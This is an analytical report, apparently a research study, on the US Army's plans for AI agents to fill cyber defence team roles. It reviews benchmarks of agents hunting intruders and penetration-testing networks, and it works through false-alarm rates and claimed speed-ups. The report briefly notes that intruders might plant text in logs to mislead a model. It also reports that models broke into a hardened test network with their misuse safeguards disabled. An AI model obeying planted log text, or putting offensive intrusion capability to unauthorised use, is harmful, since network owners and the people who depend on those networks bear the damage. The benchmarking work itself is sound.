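The most informative recent test is Wang and colleagues' *APTInvestBench*, from September 2026. They reconstructed 56 intrusions from published reports on hacking groups and mixed them with records of normal activity, totaling 16.4 million log records. They used ten of the intrusions to compare 11 models. Each agent received three leads, one from the intrusion and two from harmless activity, without being told which was which. It could search the records but not change anything, and it had to write a report citing specific records for each of the attacker's actions.

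For some models, the table gives both the share of the attacker's actions for which an agent's searches returned enough evidence and the share for which the agent also cited enough evidence in its report. Both shares exclude actions that the available records could not establish.

| Model | Enough evidence found | Enough evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 75.5% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 70.1% | 42.1% |
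| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 46.8% | 30.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 45.7% | 30.6% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 18.3% | 4.3% |
| Average of all 11 | 44.3% | 25.0% |

The better agents investigated beyond the leads they were given. In the cases with a full set of records, the queries that came with the leads returned enough evidence for only 16.4% of the actions. GPT-6-Astra's own searches raised that to 80.3%. It was also fast, with a median time of 8.2 minutes per investigation.

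Its reports were less reliable than its searches. "Found" means only that the records came back in the search results, so the agent may have overlooked some of them. Among investigations with at least three actions to find, GPT-6-Astra documented at least one action in 95.3% and at least half of them in 44.2%, but it never documented them all. An agent like this could often tell a commander that someone had broken in, but the commander could not rely on its report to list everything the intruder had done. The omissions matter most when a team moves from hunting to clearing, because a single overlooked back door might let the intruder return.

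Performance also depended on which logs were available. When Wang and colleagues removed the separate network records, the share of actions with enough cited evidence fell only from 27.5% to 25.9% across the models. But the agents no longer documented 35.5% of the actions they had documented before, though the remaining records still contained enough evidence. In one case, an agent kept looking for a web log that was no longer there and never reached the host records it needed. Cyber Protection Teams visit networks with very different logs, so an agent that does well at one base might miss the same intruder at another.

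Agents have done much worse without leads. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (April 2026) gave agents raw Windows logs containing 106 recorded attack procedures and asked for the exact times of the malicious events. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of those events, and none reached the pass mark of 50% for each type of attacker tactic.

Simbian, the security company behind the test, has also run it on a larger group of 11 models. Each hunt allowed 50 queries of a database with 75,000 to 135,000 records, and again no model passed, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*. But MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models* gives Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 46%, which is so far from 3.8% that the two figures probably measure different things. Simbian sells a security platform, so it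 benefits commercially if customers believe a general-purpose model is not enough.

These results don't show how well the newest models can hunt without leads. GPT-6-Astra is newer than the models that MSSP Alert names, and the two tests score agents differently. Still, the contrast suggests that an agent will be more useful when a person or another system gives it a starting point. In the training-base example, the intelligence report and the hypothesis provided that starting point.

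Three other tests from 2026 would be good models for an Army evaluation. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, 2026) comes closest to the host analyst's job. Anand gave five frontier models audit logs from Windows and Linux machines in more than 50 scenarios, some of them harmless, and set tasks such as finding how an intruder kept access to a computer. Performance varied with the task, model size, log format and prompt wording, so the Army would need to test its agents in the configuration it plans to use.

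*SIR-Bench* (2026) has 794 cases based on 129 incident patterns. Its scoring assumes that nothing happened unless the agent produces evidence beyond the original alert, so an agent can't earn credit by rewording the alert. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) covers 25 incidents and has a separate set of 135 alerts, some true and some false. An agent that treated every alert as an attack would do badly on that set.

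### How a live military network differs

Test designers know where the attack is because they put it there. A team on a live network may search for weeks without knowing whether there is an intruder, and on many networks there will be none. The attacks in these tests also come from known procedures and published reports, but a foreign intelligence service might save a new method for a military target.

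The intruder in stored logs cannot react to the search, but a live one might notice the agent and go quiet, delete records, or plant text in a log to mislead the model. Half of Wang and colleagues' 56 scenarios span less than about 55 hours, whereas a careful intruder may stay on a network for months and do very little on any given day. Military networks may also include old or specialised equipment that produces unfamiliar logs.

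The agents in Wang and colleagues' test had no administrator to ask about the network. In the training-base example, this kind of help reduced 46 suspicious computers to one, so the test may have been harder than real work in this respect. The agents also worked alone and within a fixed budget, while ARCYBER could let several agents search every day and check each other's findings.

### Why false alarms matter so much

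Even a very accurate agent can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose an agent examines 100,000 events, 10 of them hostile, and it detects 99% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented and do not describe any ARCYBER agent.

The agent will flag about 10 hostile events (99% of 10 is 9.9). It will also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, which is 1% of the other 99,990. The share of alarms that are real is therefore:

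9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 999.9) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%

At five minutes per alarm, a person would need about 84 hours to check the whole batch. This would be a heavy burden for ARCYBER, because people were still checking all the agents' work in October. If the command instead let an agent block whatever it flagged, the agent would interrupt about 100 legitimate activities for every hostile one.

Better detection would hardly help, because even if an agent caught all 10 hostile events, about 99% of its alarms would still be false. But cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would leave only about 10 false alarms, so roughly half of all alarms would be real.

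Attacks are realistically rare in this example, at least for alerts. Wang and colleagues cite a study of a real security centre where only 0.01% of network alerts, or 10 in 100,000, came from true attacks. In their own test data, about 0.064% of the records are hostile. At that rate, the imaginary agent's alarms would be right about 6% of the time rather than 1%, so even a realistic test can make an agent's alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in service. Their main scores also measure how much of the attack an agent documented, not how often it flagged a harmless program or user.

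Having two kinds of analyst helps because the second can check the first. Suppose a host analyst agent re-examines all the alarms above, dismisses 99% of the false ones and keeps 90% of the real ones. About 10 false alarms and 9 real ones would remain, which a person could check in under two hours, but the host analyst would also have dismissed one real attack. The calculation assumes that the two agents make unrelated mistakes. If ARCYBER built both on the same model, they might well mistake the same unusual but harmless activity, such as a contractor's monthly visit, for an attack, and far more than 10 false alarms would remain.

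## The analytic support officer and the data engineer

Cleaner data and better detection methods can reduce the false alarms that would otherwise overwhelm the people checking an agent's work. The data engineer collects records from many sensors and puts them into one consistent, searchable form. The analytic support officer uses these records to build "analytics", which are saved searches, statistical tests or trained models that other analysts can run. ARCYBER has announced agents for both jobs, and the only performance figure Eubank has given compares an agent with an analytic support officer.

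### The official definitions

Neither job had an entry in the Pentagon's catalogue of work roles in June 2026. *DOD 8140 Deep Dive* (Isnor, 2026), a set of slides from the department's chief information office, listed both as "under review". That list also includes roles already in the catalogue, and the next version of the catalogue was due to add two different roles. The slides place both jobs under "cyber effects", the group that includes the network analyst and the host analyst, so the department seems to regard them as part of cyber operations rather than general data work.

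Eubank said in August that ARCYBER trains every agent in a work role, but for these two jobs, outsiders have no official task list to check the agents against. The Army may well have an internal list, since it requires the data engineers it hires to earn certification under an Army job qualification record.

That requirement comes from a job advertisement on USAJOBS, the federal government's recruitment site, which closed on 6 August 2026. The advertisement is the best public description of the data engineer's work. The Cyber Protection Brigade wanted an expert for the support element of a Cyber Protection Team, so the Army puts data engineers on its teams, even though the Air Force's manual has no such position. The engineer sets up databases that automatically take in streaming data and convert it to a standard form. The engineer also looks for useful sources of data, makes sure the team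 uses them lawfully, helps map the network for a hunt, and advises mission commanders on the adversary's activity. The engineer travels for about 30% of the year.

The closest published role is probably DoD Cyber Exchange's *Data Operations Specialist*. Its core tasks include cleaning large, mismatched data sets and building automated pipelines, but none involves hunting for an intruder, so an agent that could do all of them would still be unable to do part of the job the brigade advertised.

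The main sources on the analytic support officer are two Army articles from June 2025. Szewczyk and Ehrnstein describe officers who turn records into "features" (measurable properties such as the number of failed log-ins per hour). The officers build machine-learning models and charts from these features, test and refine their methods during operations, and then automate the detection. Roman (2025), in *U.S. Army Elevates Analytic Support Officers to Key Developmental Roles*, adds that they specialise in finding intruders who match no known signature, and that they lead the analytic side of an operation. The Army has counted the job as an important career step for captains and majors since fiscal year 2025. Both articles contain more praise for the job than detail about what it involves, and neither gives the length of a typical project.

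### From raw logs to a detection method

Suppose a hacking group smuggles files out of networks through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to turn a name, such as a website's, into a numerical address. The group's program cuts a file into pieces, disguises each piece as part of a long name, and requests the address of each name. The requests reach a server the group controls, which puts the file back together. Many firewalls let DNS requests through because much ordinary software depends on them. A team at a fictional Army hospital with 2,000 computers wants a way to spot the smuggling.

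MITRE advises analysts to decide which data they need and then have the network's owners set up sensors to collect it. This team needs to know which computer made each DNS request, when, and for what domain name. The data engineer obtains 14 days of records from the hospital's DNS server, a second server at an outlying clinic, and a sensor the team brought.

The 60 million records are not yet usable. The hospital's server logs local time, while the clinic's server uses Coordinated Universal Time, which is six hours ahead. The three sources use different labels for the same information, and 19 million of the sensor's records duplicate requests logged by the hospital's server. The data engineer converts the times, standardises the labels and removes the duplicates, which leaves 41 million records.

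These records identify each computer only by a numerical address, which the hospital reassigns every few days, so the data engineer uses the hospital's assignment records to attach a machine's name to each request. The clinic's server logged nothing for three days, and the data engineer marks the gap so that nobody mistakes the missing records for a lack of network activity.

Military network defenders have wanted this kind of consistency for at least a decade. In 2016, INFORMS, a professional association for operations research, published a plan for linked analytics platforms whose data sets would share terms and structure. ARCYBER has a "big data platform" called Gabriel Nimbus, according to the U.S. Army's *Career Path Pivot*. The platform would be a natural place for data engineer agents to work, though none of the reports on Eubank's talks mentions it.

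The analytic support officer now has to find a sign of smuggling that a computer can count. A program sending out a file requests hundreds of very long names under one domain (the part of a name that an organisation registers), while ordinary browsing requests few. Using the first week of records, the officer writes a rule that flags any computer requesting more than 200 different names of over 40 characters under one domain in an hour.

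The rule flags 312 computers. The hospital's administrators recognise that 300 of them run antivirus software that checks suspicious files through DNS. Another 11 are medical scanners reporting to their manufacturer. The officer excludes the two companies' domains and passes the last computer to a host analyst.

The officer still doesn't know what the rule misses. MITRE recommends testing analytics with people who imitate an attacker, so a colleague smuggles out a harmless file at three speeds. The rule catches the fast and medium transfers but misses the slow one, which uses 60 names an hour for a day. The officer adds a second rule with a limit of 1,000 names in 24 hours, which catches the slow transfer's 1,440. The officer then runs both rules on the second week of records, which weren't used to write them, and they produce three false alarms.

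Other teams can use the rules only if they know what the rules detect and which records the rules need. *Disciplined analysis drives comprehensive cyber defense* (Gunn, 2025) describes how the Defense Information Systems Agency, which defends a network with more than 2.4 million users, handles this. Its analysts keep their analytics in a central store and are moving to a common set of up to 24 labels for each one, covering the threat it targets. A separate tool shows them which attack techniques their analytics don't yet cover. A team that used the hospital's rules on another network would have to tune them again, because the harmless software there would be different.

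| Step | Who does it | What an agent could automate | Mistake that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the requests | Data engineer | Connecting to known sources and watching for gaps | Missing a server that nobody listed |
| Clean and combine them | Data engineer | Nearly all of it | Shifting the clinic's times by six hours |
| Attach machine names | Data engineer | Matching requests to assignment records | Blaming the wrong computer |
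| Write the rule | Analytic support officer | Trying hundreds of possible measures and limits | Fitting one week so closely that the rule fails on the next |
| Rule out harmless software | Analytic support officer and administrators | Grouping alarms that look alike | Excluding a domain that the intruder also uses |
| Test the rule | Analytic support officer and a colleague | Generating imitation attacks and scoring the results | Testing only attacks that resemble the rule |
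| Share it | Analytic support officer | Drafting the labels and instructions | Leaving out a type of record the rule needs |

These jobs suit agents in one respect, because most of the steps are programming and an agent can see at once whether its script has run. But a script can run without errors and still produce wrong data. If an agent failed to convert the clinic's times, every record would look normal, but a request made at 8 p.m. would appear to have been made in the middle of the night. The host analyst might then waste a day investigating a nurse who had been working an evening shift. People can catch some of these errors with simple tests, such as making one DNS request at a known time and checking that it appears correctly in the finished table.

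Air Combat Command strictly controls changes to the hardware and software baseline of its hunting system, but does not monitor scripts as part of it. This may be sensible when a few analysts write scripts by hand, but an agent could write hundreds in a day. If the Army's rules are similar, its teams would need a new way to track which script produced which result.

### Two days against six months

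According to Ceder, Eubank told the October conference that an agent could do in two days work that had taken an analytic support officer six months. Ceder's paraphrase leaves it unclear whether the agent had done the work, because "could complete" might describe a finished job or an estimate. The officer's six months are in the past tense, which suggests a real, completed project.

If the agent repeated a completed project, it had a considerable head start. The officer would already have found the data, learned which approaches failed and settled on a question worth answering. Even if nobody showed the agent the officer's solution, the people who set the task would have known what to ask for. But ARCYBER would also have had a good way to judge the agent's work, by comparing the two results.

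Ceder does not name the task, and the job includes very different kinds. Rewriting several hundred old detection rules for a new system could take an officer six months. An agent might do it in two days, and people could check the new rules by running them alongside the old ones. Finding an unknown intruder in a year of logs could also take six months, but if an agent found nothing after two days, its supervisors would not know whether it had missed something. Developing a single analytic can also be a research project. In 2016, according to INFORMS, the team behind the linked platforms gave some problems to outside partners such as the US Military Academy at West Point.

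Ceder also does not report how ARCYBER judged the result. The agent may have matched the officer's findings or caught simulated attacks in new data, either of which would show that it had done the officer's job, or it may only have produced a program that ran without errors.

Checking time has a large effect on the comparison. Six months contain about 126 working days, at 21 a month, so the basic speed-up is:

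126 ÷ 2 = 63

Now assume that people need 10 working days to check the agent's work. Eubank gave no such figure, so the 10 days are only an illustration:

126 ÷ (2 + 10) = 10.5

| Assumed checking time (working days) | Total time (working days) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 63 times |
| 2 | 4 | 31.5 times |
| 10 | 12 | 10.5 times |
| 40 | 42 | 3 times |
| 124 | 126 | None |

The top row did not apply in October, when Eubank said that all the agents' work had a human in the loop. When checking takes 10 days, even an agent that finished instantly would raise the speed-up only from 10.5 to 12.6 times. ARCYBER would gain more by finding quicker ways to check, such as running standard sets of simulated attacks against every new rule.

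The officer's six months probably included some checking, because Szewczyk and Ehrnstein describe testing and refinement as part of the job. If Eubank compared an agent's first draft with an officer's tested product, the figure of 63 times is too high.

The calculation also assumes that the agent's work passes the 10-day check. If half of its results fail and an officer then has to do the whole job, the average time is 12 days plus half of 126, or 75 days, and the speed-up drops to 1.7 times. If the agent tries again instead, with an even chance of success each time, it needs two attempts on average, which take 24 days, for a speed-up of about 5 times. Retrying is therefore faster than handing the job to an officer, provided the check catches the failures.

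The officer may not have spent all six months working. If 42 of the 126 days went on waiting for network owners to hand over their records, an agent would have to wait too. With two days of work and 10 of checking, the agent would take 54 days in total, which is 2.3 times as fast. An officer with other duties might have spent only a quarter of the time on the project, or 31.5 days. An agent that took 12 days, including checking, would then be 2.6 times as fast.

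The speedup also depends on whether time is measured in working hours or calendar days. An agent that runs day and night for two days works 48 hours, while an officer who works 126 eight-hour days over six months works 1,008 hours, so the agent is 21 times as fast. In calendar time, six months is about 182 days, so the agent is 91 times as fast. A commander waiting for an answer would care most about calendar time.

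Even at the lower figures, the agent could be valuable. With 10 days of checking, it would save 116 of the officer's 126 working days, assuming it needed no other help. A Cyber Protection Team visits a network only briefly, so a rule that takes six months to develop is useful mainly on later missions. If development took only 12 working days, the team might be able to use the rule before going home.

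Eubank's figure is easy to believe for a well-defined programming or data-cleaning task, especially one an officer had already worked through, but much harder to believe for finding an intruder who matches no known signature, which Roman puts at the centre of the job.

### Other evidence about agents and data work

Like Eubank, another official expects AI to save a lot of time. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity chief of the National Security Agency, which gathers foreign signals intelligence and helps protect sensitive government networks, predicted in September that AI would do tasks that take days or weeks "much faster". The prediction includes no number, so it cannot corroborate Eubank's figure.

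Tests of agents on detection rules are closer to this work. *A Survey on Agentic Security* gives 92% precision for one rule-writing system, so a person reviewing 100 items of its output would have to find about eight wrong ones. The system also missed 2% of the right answers, which would be harder to find because the reviewer would have to go back to the original threat reports.

Those percentages measure the quality of the drafts, not how the rules perform on a network. The hospital's first rule, for example, did what the officer intended and still flagged 311 harmless computers. The figures also include no comparison with the time a person would take. They suggest that an agent could write a first draft of a rule, which is one row of the table above, but not that it could finish six months of an officer's work.

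The investigation tests by Wu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues are relevant to the analytic support officer's job because the agents had to query large collections of logs. In both, however, the researchers had assembled the records beforehand, so most of the data engineer's work was already done. Missing logs can mislead an investigating agent, as they did in Wang and colleagues' test, so an agent acting as data engineer would need to notice such gaps and warn the other agents.

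ARCYBER's choice to avoid commercial frontier models makes it even harder to apply outside results to its agents. The command could test Eubank's claim itself, using the officer's project if it is finished. It would give an agent the original raw logs and question, and record every hour people spent preparing the data, guiding the agent and checking its work. It could then run the officer's method and the agent's on a new month of records containing simulated attacks that neither the officer nor the agent had seen, and count the attacks each method missed.

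## Leaders, planners and exploitation analysts: where the agent list and the team list differ

ARCYBER has announced agents for the four analyst and data jobs on a Cyber Protection Team. There are no reports of an agent for the other six positions: the headquarters staff, the team lead, the mission element lead, the crew lead, the all-source analyst and the network technician. In August 2026 ARCYBER also announced agents that work as developers, exploitation analysts and a red team, which are not standard positions on a protection team.

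The first gap may be smaller than it looks. Lawrence mentions analytic support and network analysts "among other roles", and Eubank told the August conference, "You name the work role, we're creating," according to DefenseScoop. The all-source analyst and the network technician are in official catalogues of work roles, so ARCYBER could build agents for them in its usual way. The mission element lead and the crew lead have no entry because Air Combat Command fills those positions with host or network analysts. If ARCYBER did the same, a network analyst agent could lead a crew without "crew lead" appearing on a list of agents.

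### What the leads do

A mission element lead writes the overall plan and the daily plans, controls the equipment, and combines the crews' reports and questions before they go to headquarters. The lead also decides who should talk to whom during the mission, and how. If the crews can't finish within their authorised window, the lead asks headquarters for more time or recommends moving the work to the next window.

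Suppose a crew at an Army airfield has two hours left in its mission window when it finds a hidden program on the server that handles fuel orders. The host analyst wants 90 minutes to copy the server's memory. The administrators want to switch the server off at once, which would erase the memory and delay refuelling. The lead has to decide what to recommend, persuade the administrators and ask for an extension. An agent could work out the timings and draft the request in seconds, but the administrators control the server and only headquarters can extend the window.

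Some of a lead's duties exist only because crews are human. Air Combat Command normally limits a duty period to 12 hours and requires 10 hours of rest beforehand. Before each event, every operator gives the crew lead a worksheet on personal risk factors, and crews that work around the clock hold a briefing at each change of shift. The lead of an agent crew could drop most of these duties.

An Air Force mission element lead may also depart from standing guidance when there is a serious danger to life or equipment. In rare cases, a lead who can't reach a superior may decide whether to use an unapproved tool. An agent in this position would therefore have authority to make exceptions, while people at ARCYBER were still checking even routine work in October.

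### Intelligence and equipment

An agent could do much of the all-source analyst's reading and drafting, but the job also depends on cooperation from the intelligence agencies. CISA's *Ability ID*, part of the US civilian cybersecurity agency's job catalogue, lists continuous consultation with experts inside and outside the organisation among the abilities an all-source analyst needs. An agent could send requests at any hour, but it could not make an agency answer sooner, and the agency would have to decide whether to let an agent read its secret reports.

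The network technician's job is partly physical. Air Force support staff install the team's equipment, replace broken parts and wipe systems before using them at a different level of classification. When crews travel, they carry components in their hand luggage where possible to prevent tampering. Rykowski told reporters in 2017 that the equipment may also need changes on arrival because the network may differ from what the team expected, according to C4ISRNET. An agent could reconfigure the software, but a person would have to bring the equipment and plug it in. ARCYBER could avoid some of this work by leaving sensors permanently on the networks it cares about most.

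### How long a mission takes

The best public evidence on planning is the study by Wleklinski and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School. They compiled their 126 tasks by listing everything the six-step process in the 2020 edition of CWP 3-33.4 requires or implies. They also counted 23 deliverables, such as a threat assessment, and judged only eight essential for moving from one step to the next.

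Wleklinski and colleagues then put the tasks into a project timeline and gave them ideal durations of one or two days. They assumed that everyone was available, the organisations coordinated without delay, and nobody had to redo anything. The process would still take 28 days, which they consider too slow for current threats, and they expect real missions to take significantly longer.

Wleklinski and colleagues calculated the 28 days and did not time any missions. The figure is hard to reconcile with their claim that teams must complete all 126 tasks one after another, because at a day each that would take at least 126 days. Many of the tasks must overlap in the timeline, and the chart allows some to start or finish together. They also write that delays make the total time grow "exponentially", but in a simple sequence delays only add up, so a one-day task that takes four days delays the mission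 by three. Cyber Command updated the publication in 2022, and real teams may never have followed the written process closely. The researchers recommend checking this and comparing the model with past missions.

The paper finds that a Cyber Protection Team shares its work with three other organisations: the operations section of the headquarters above it, the command that needs help, and the intelligence agencies. For each deliverable, one organisation is accountable and others may have to support it. Planners at the headquarters run much of the process before the team takes over in the fifth step, so an all-agent team would still depend on human planners unless ARCYBER replaced them too.

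The first column of the table follows the study. The other two are inferences from its description of each step.

| Step | What faster analysis could shorten | What would still have to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Set objectives and guidance | Summarising the intelligence or alert that triggered the mission | Commanders agreeing on the mission's purpose |
| Identify and rank the terrain | Mapping the network and studying the adversary | Access for the site survey, and the owner's view of what matters most |
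| Analyse capabilities and assign forces | Matching the job to the available crews and tools | Agreement on scope with the supported commander's staff |
| Produce and send orders | Drafting the orders | Headquarters approving them |
| Plan and carry out the mission | Most of the searching and report writing | Access to the network and the owner's consent to changes |
| Assess the results | Comparing the results with the objectives | Headquarters deciding what to do differently |

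Suppose that 10 of the 28 days are analysis and the other 18 are spent on coordination, approvals and access. If agents did the analysis 63 times as fast, the figure that Eubank's comparison implies when nobody checks the work, the mission would take:

18 + (10 ÷ 63) ≈ 18.2 days

The whole mission would be only about 1.5 times as fast. Wleklinski and colleagues suggest cutting the 23 deliverables to the eight essential ones. This might save more time than writing all 23 faster, because somebody still has to read each one.

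Agents would remove some causes of delay that the study left out of its best case. They do not fall ill, for example, and ARCYBER could run more copies when several tasks are ready at once. But the study also mentions commanders who cannot agree on a budget, which agents would not fix, and staff who misunderstand what a commander wants, a mistake agents could also make.

Keeping agents on a network between missions might help most. They could keep its map up to date, so the team would not have to start the second step from scratch. The network's owner would have to agree in advance, and the agents' work would be closer to that of the network's permanent defenders.

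### Developers, exploitation analysts and red-team agents

An exploitation analyst finds ways into other people's networks, usually to collect intelligence. DoD Cyber Exchange's *Exploitation Analyst* defines the role as identifying gaps in access and collection, and penetrating targeted networks. Its tasks include researching targets, planning how to exploit their weaknesses and leading exploitation operations. This work suits teams that watch or attack foreign adversaries much better than a team that defends the Army's own networks. The Air Force's list of protection team positions does not include the role, and Lawrence mentions it among the first that the task force developed, before discussing the planned protection team.

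As with the host analyst, the job title alone gives little information about what ARCYBER's agent can do. All eight core items for exploitation analysts are general knowledge, such as networking and cybersecurity law, and the tasks specific to the job are all classed as "additional".

Developers write the tools that other cyber specialists use. They probably support several kinds of team, since the exploitation analyst's tasks include telling developers what a new tool needs to do. Neither the Air Force's manual nor the Army's 2017 description lists a separate developer on a protection team, though the teams write some software themselves. Air Force host analysts, for example, can write scripts that check the health of a particular kind of computer.

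The "agentic red team" that AFCEA reported in August is closer to the Cyber Protection Brigade's own work, because the brigade has had a red-team mission since the end of 2024. But a red team is a separate unit from a protection team.

Protection teams carry out some attacks themselves when they assess a network. The Air Force's hunting system can imitate an adversary's activity to test defences. federalgovernmentjobs.us' *IT Cybersecurity Specialist INFOSEC*, a reposted federal job advertisement, lists penetration testing among the duties of a protection team crew member. A penetration test is an authorised attack on a network to find weaknesses that need fixing. ARCYBER's exploitation and red-team agents could therefore help assess networks, but they would be doing part of an analyst's job rather than filling a vacant position.

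### How agents compare with professional penetration testers

Researchers have compared agents with people more directly in penetration testing than in hunting. The most realistic comparison is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025). The Stanford-led team gave ten professionals and several AI agents access to a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and could work for up to 10 hours over four days. The agents included ARTEMIS, which the researchers had built. It ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first 10.

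Participants earned points for each weakness they found, based on its severity and how technically difficult it was to find and exploit. The table shows the top three and selected lower-ranked agents.

| Rank | Participant | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
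| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. It would also have come second on severity alone, without the extra points for difficulty. Its main disadvantage was false alarms. Two of its 11 findings were wrong, while eight of the ten professionals made no invalid submissions. ARTEMIS also struggled with programs that require a graphical interface.

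The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional at $60, at the prices of the time. Lin and colleagues emphasise a cheaper version, which cost about $18 an hour but came seventh.

Comparing one agent with one person also understates what a group of people can do. The ten professionals together found 49 different weaknesses, most of which were each found by only one or two people. The better version of ARTEMIS found nine. ARCYBER could run many copies of an agent, but copies of the same model might keep finding the same weaknesses.

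The test was easier than a real attack in one important way, because the university's IT staff knew about it and approved actions they would otherwise have blocked. Lin and colleagues also warn that their sample was too small for reliable statistical tests, and each version of ARTEMIS had only one run.

The study offers some evidence that software can do part of the missing crew leads' job, even if it can't negotiate with a network's owner. ARTEMIS has a supervisor model that gives tasks to other agents and a separate component that checks their findings. Using GPT-5, it outscored five of the professionals, while Codex with the same model outscored two and CyAgent none. This was partly because Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, but keeping a crew at work is part of a lead's job.

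Coordination is still a weak point. A review of 111 studies found that penetration-testing agents lose track of what they have learned and the access they have gained between stages of a test (Markovic, 2026, *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*). With a similar lapse on a protection team, a host analyst agent could fail to examine a server that a network analyst agent has flagged.

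The models in the Stanford-led study are old, and newer ones are much stronger. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) says earlier prototypes matched junior testers and asks whether ordinary 2026 models beat human testers. Reported success rates for one of those prototypes have since risen by a factor of 16 to 25.

The clearest jump came on 1 December 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished before an unrelated technical fault stopped its last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*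 (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so members of the public would not get the same results. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

The difference was much smaller in the intrusion-hunting test by Wang and colleagues, where GPT-6 Astra documented about six percentage points more of the attacker's actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. This contrast is a reason not to treat success at breaking into networks as evidence that an agent can hunt. It doesn't prove that AI is improving faster at attack than at defence, because AISI counted only complete successes, and a modest improvement can move such a count from none to all.

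People still do better than AI agents on some tests. In November 2026 the security companies NetSPI and Synack compared 22 agent configurations with 425 human assessments on five web applications. The human testers beat the best agents by 23 percentage points (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI pentesting agents still lag behind human experts*). Both companies sell penetration testing, so they have a commercial interest in the result. In results from Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, teams that used AI solved challenges faster, but the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team (Pogorelec, 2026, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*).

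These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. An attacker needs only one way into a network, and in AISI's test the strongest models found one reliably. A tester working for the network's owner needs to find as many weaknesses as possible, which is closer to what a Cyber Protection Team does. Differences between the models may also explain part of the gap. None of the results applies directly to ARCYBER's agents, since the command has avoided commercial frontier models.

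### Every position and the evidence for an agent

The table rates how well each announced agent matches a position on a human team. A strong match means that the agent has the title of a standard team position, even if no one has shown that it can do the job. Nearly all the role names come from reporters' paraphrases, but DefenseScoop quotes Eubank using the term "red team."

| Position | Agent announced? | Date | Wording of the source | Strength of the match |
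|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters staff | Only help with office work | August 2026 | "helping write sit reps" (Eubank, quoted by DefenseScoop) | Weak: one small part of the job |
| Team lead | No | None | None | None |
| Mission element lead | No | None | None | None, though an analyst agent could fill the position |
| Crew lead | No | None | None | None, though an analyst agent could fill the position |
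| Network analyst | Yes | October 2026 | "network analysts" (Lawrence) | Strong: named as part of the planned team |
| Host analyst | Yes | August 2026 | "host analysts" (DefenseScoop) | Strong: a standard position, though no report names it as part of the planned team |
| Network technician | No | None | None | None |
| All-source analyst | No | None | None | None |
| Analytic support officer | Yes | October 2026 | "analytic support" (Lawrence); "analytics support officer" (Ceder) | Fairly strong: named as part of the planned team, but some officers work outside teams |
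| Data engineer | Yes | August and October 2026 | "data engineers" (DefenseScoop and Lawrence) | Fairly strong: the Army has advertised this job on a team, but the Air Force has no such position |
| Planner at the headquarters above the team | No | None | None | None: the job is outside the team |
| Developer | Yes | August 2026 | "developers" (DefenseScoop) | Weak: no separate position on the team |
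| Exploitation analyst | Yes | August and October 2026 | "exploitation analysts" (DefenseScoop and Lawrence) | Weak: mainly an offensive and intelligence job |
| Red-team member | Yes | August 2026 | "agentic red teaming" (Eubank, quoted by DefenseScoop) | Weak: the same brigade, but a separate unit |

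## How the agents are trained, supervised and given more freedom

An agent's job title doesn't show what it is allowed to do. A network analyst agent could be a search tool whose work a person approves at every stage, or a program that changes settings on a live network by itself. Under the ARCYBER procedure that Eubank outlined in August and October 2026, agents start with tight limits and gain freedom as they learn.

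### From a work role to the Army's network

According to AFCEA, Eubank told the August panel that each agent starts with a work role and the matching job qualification record. The task force trains the agent and sends it on a mission "with a human watching". The agent delivers its results, people show it how to correct its mistakes, and it retrains. Eubank described the next stage in October, according to Lawrence: "As they get trained and learn, we open the framework up."

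DefenseScoop quotes Eubank as saying that the agents train "to the same standard that humans get trained". That standard is changing. In November Mark Gorak, a senior official in the Pentagon's chief information office, said the department would put job candidates in a cyber range (a simulated network) and test them on everything the role requires. Vincent (2026) reports in *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* that candidates will have a strict time limit and may use AI.

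A range test would suit agents too, and ARCYBER could run it hundreds of times on different networks. It would need those repeated runs because the same model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. Even if an agent passed all 20 trials, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

Air Force analysts repeat certain tasks every few months because people get out of practice. Agents don't get out of practice, but they still need retesting because their behaviour may change whenever ARCYBER retrains them, gives them a new tool or moves them to another network.

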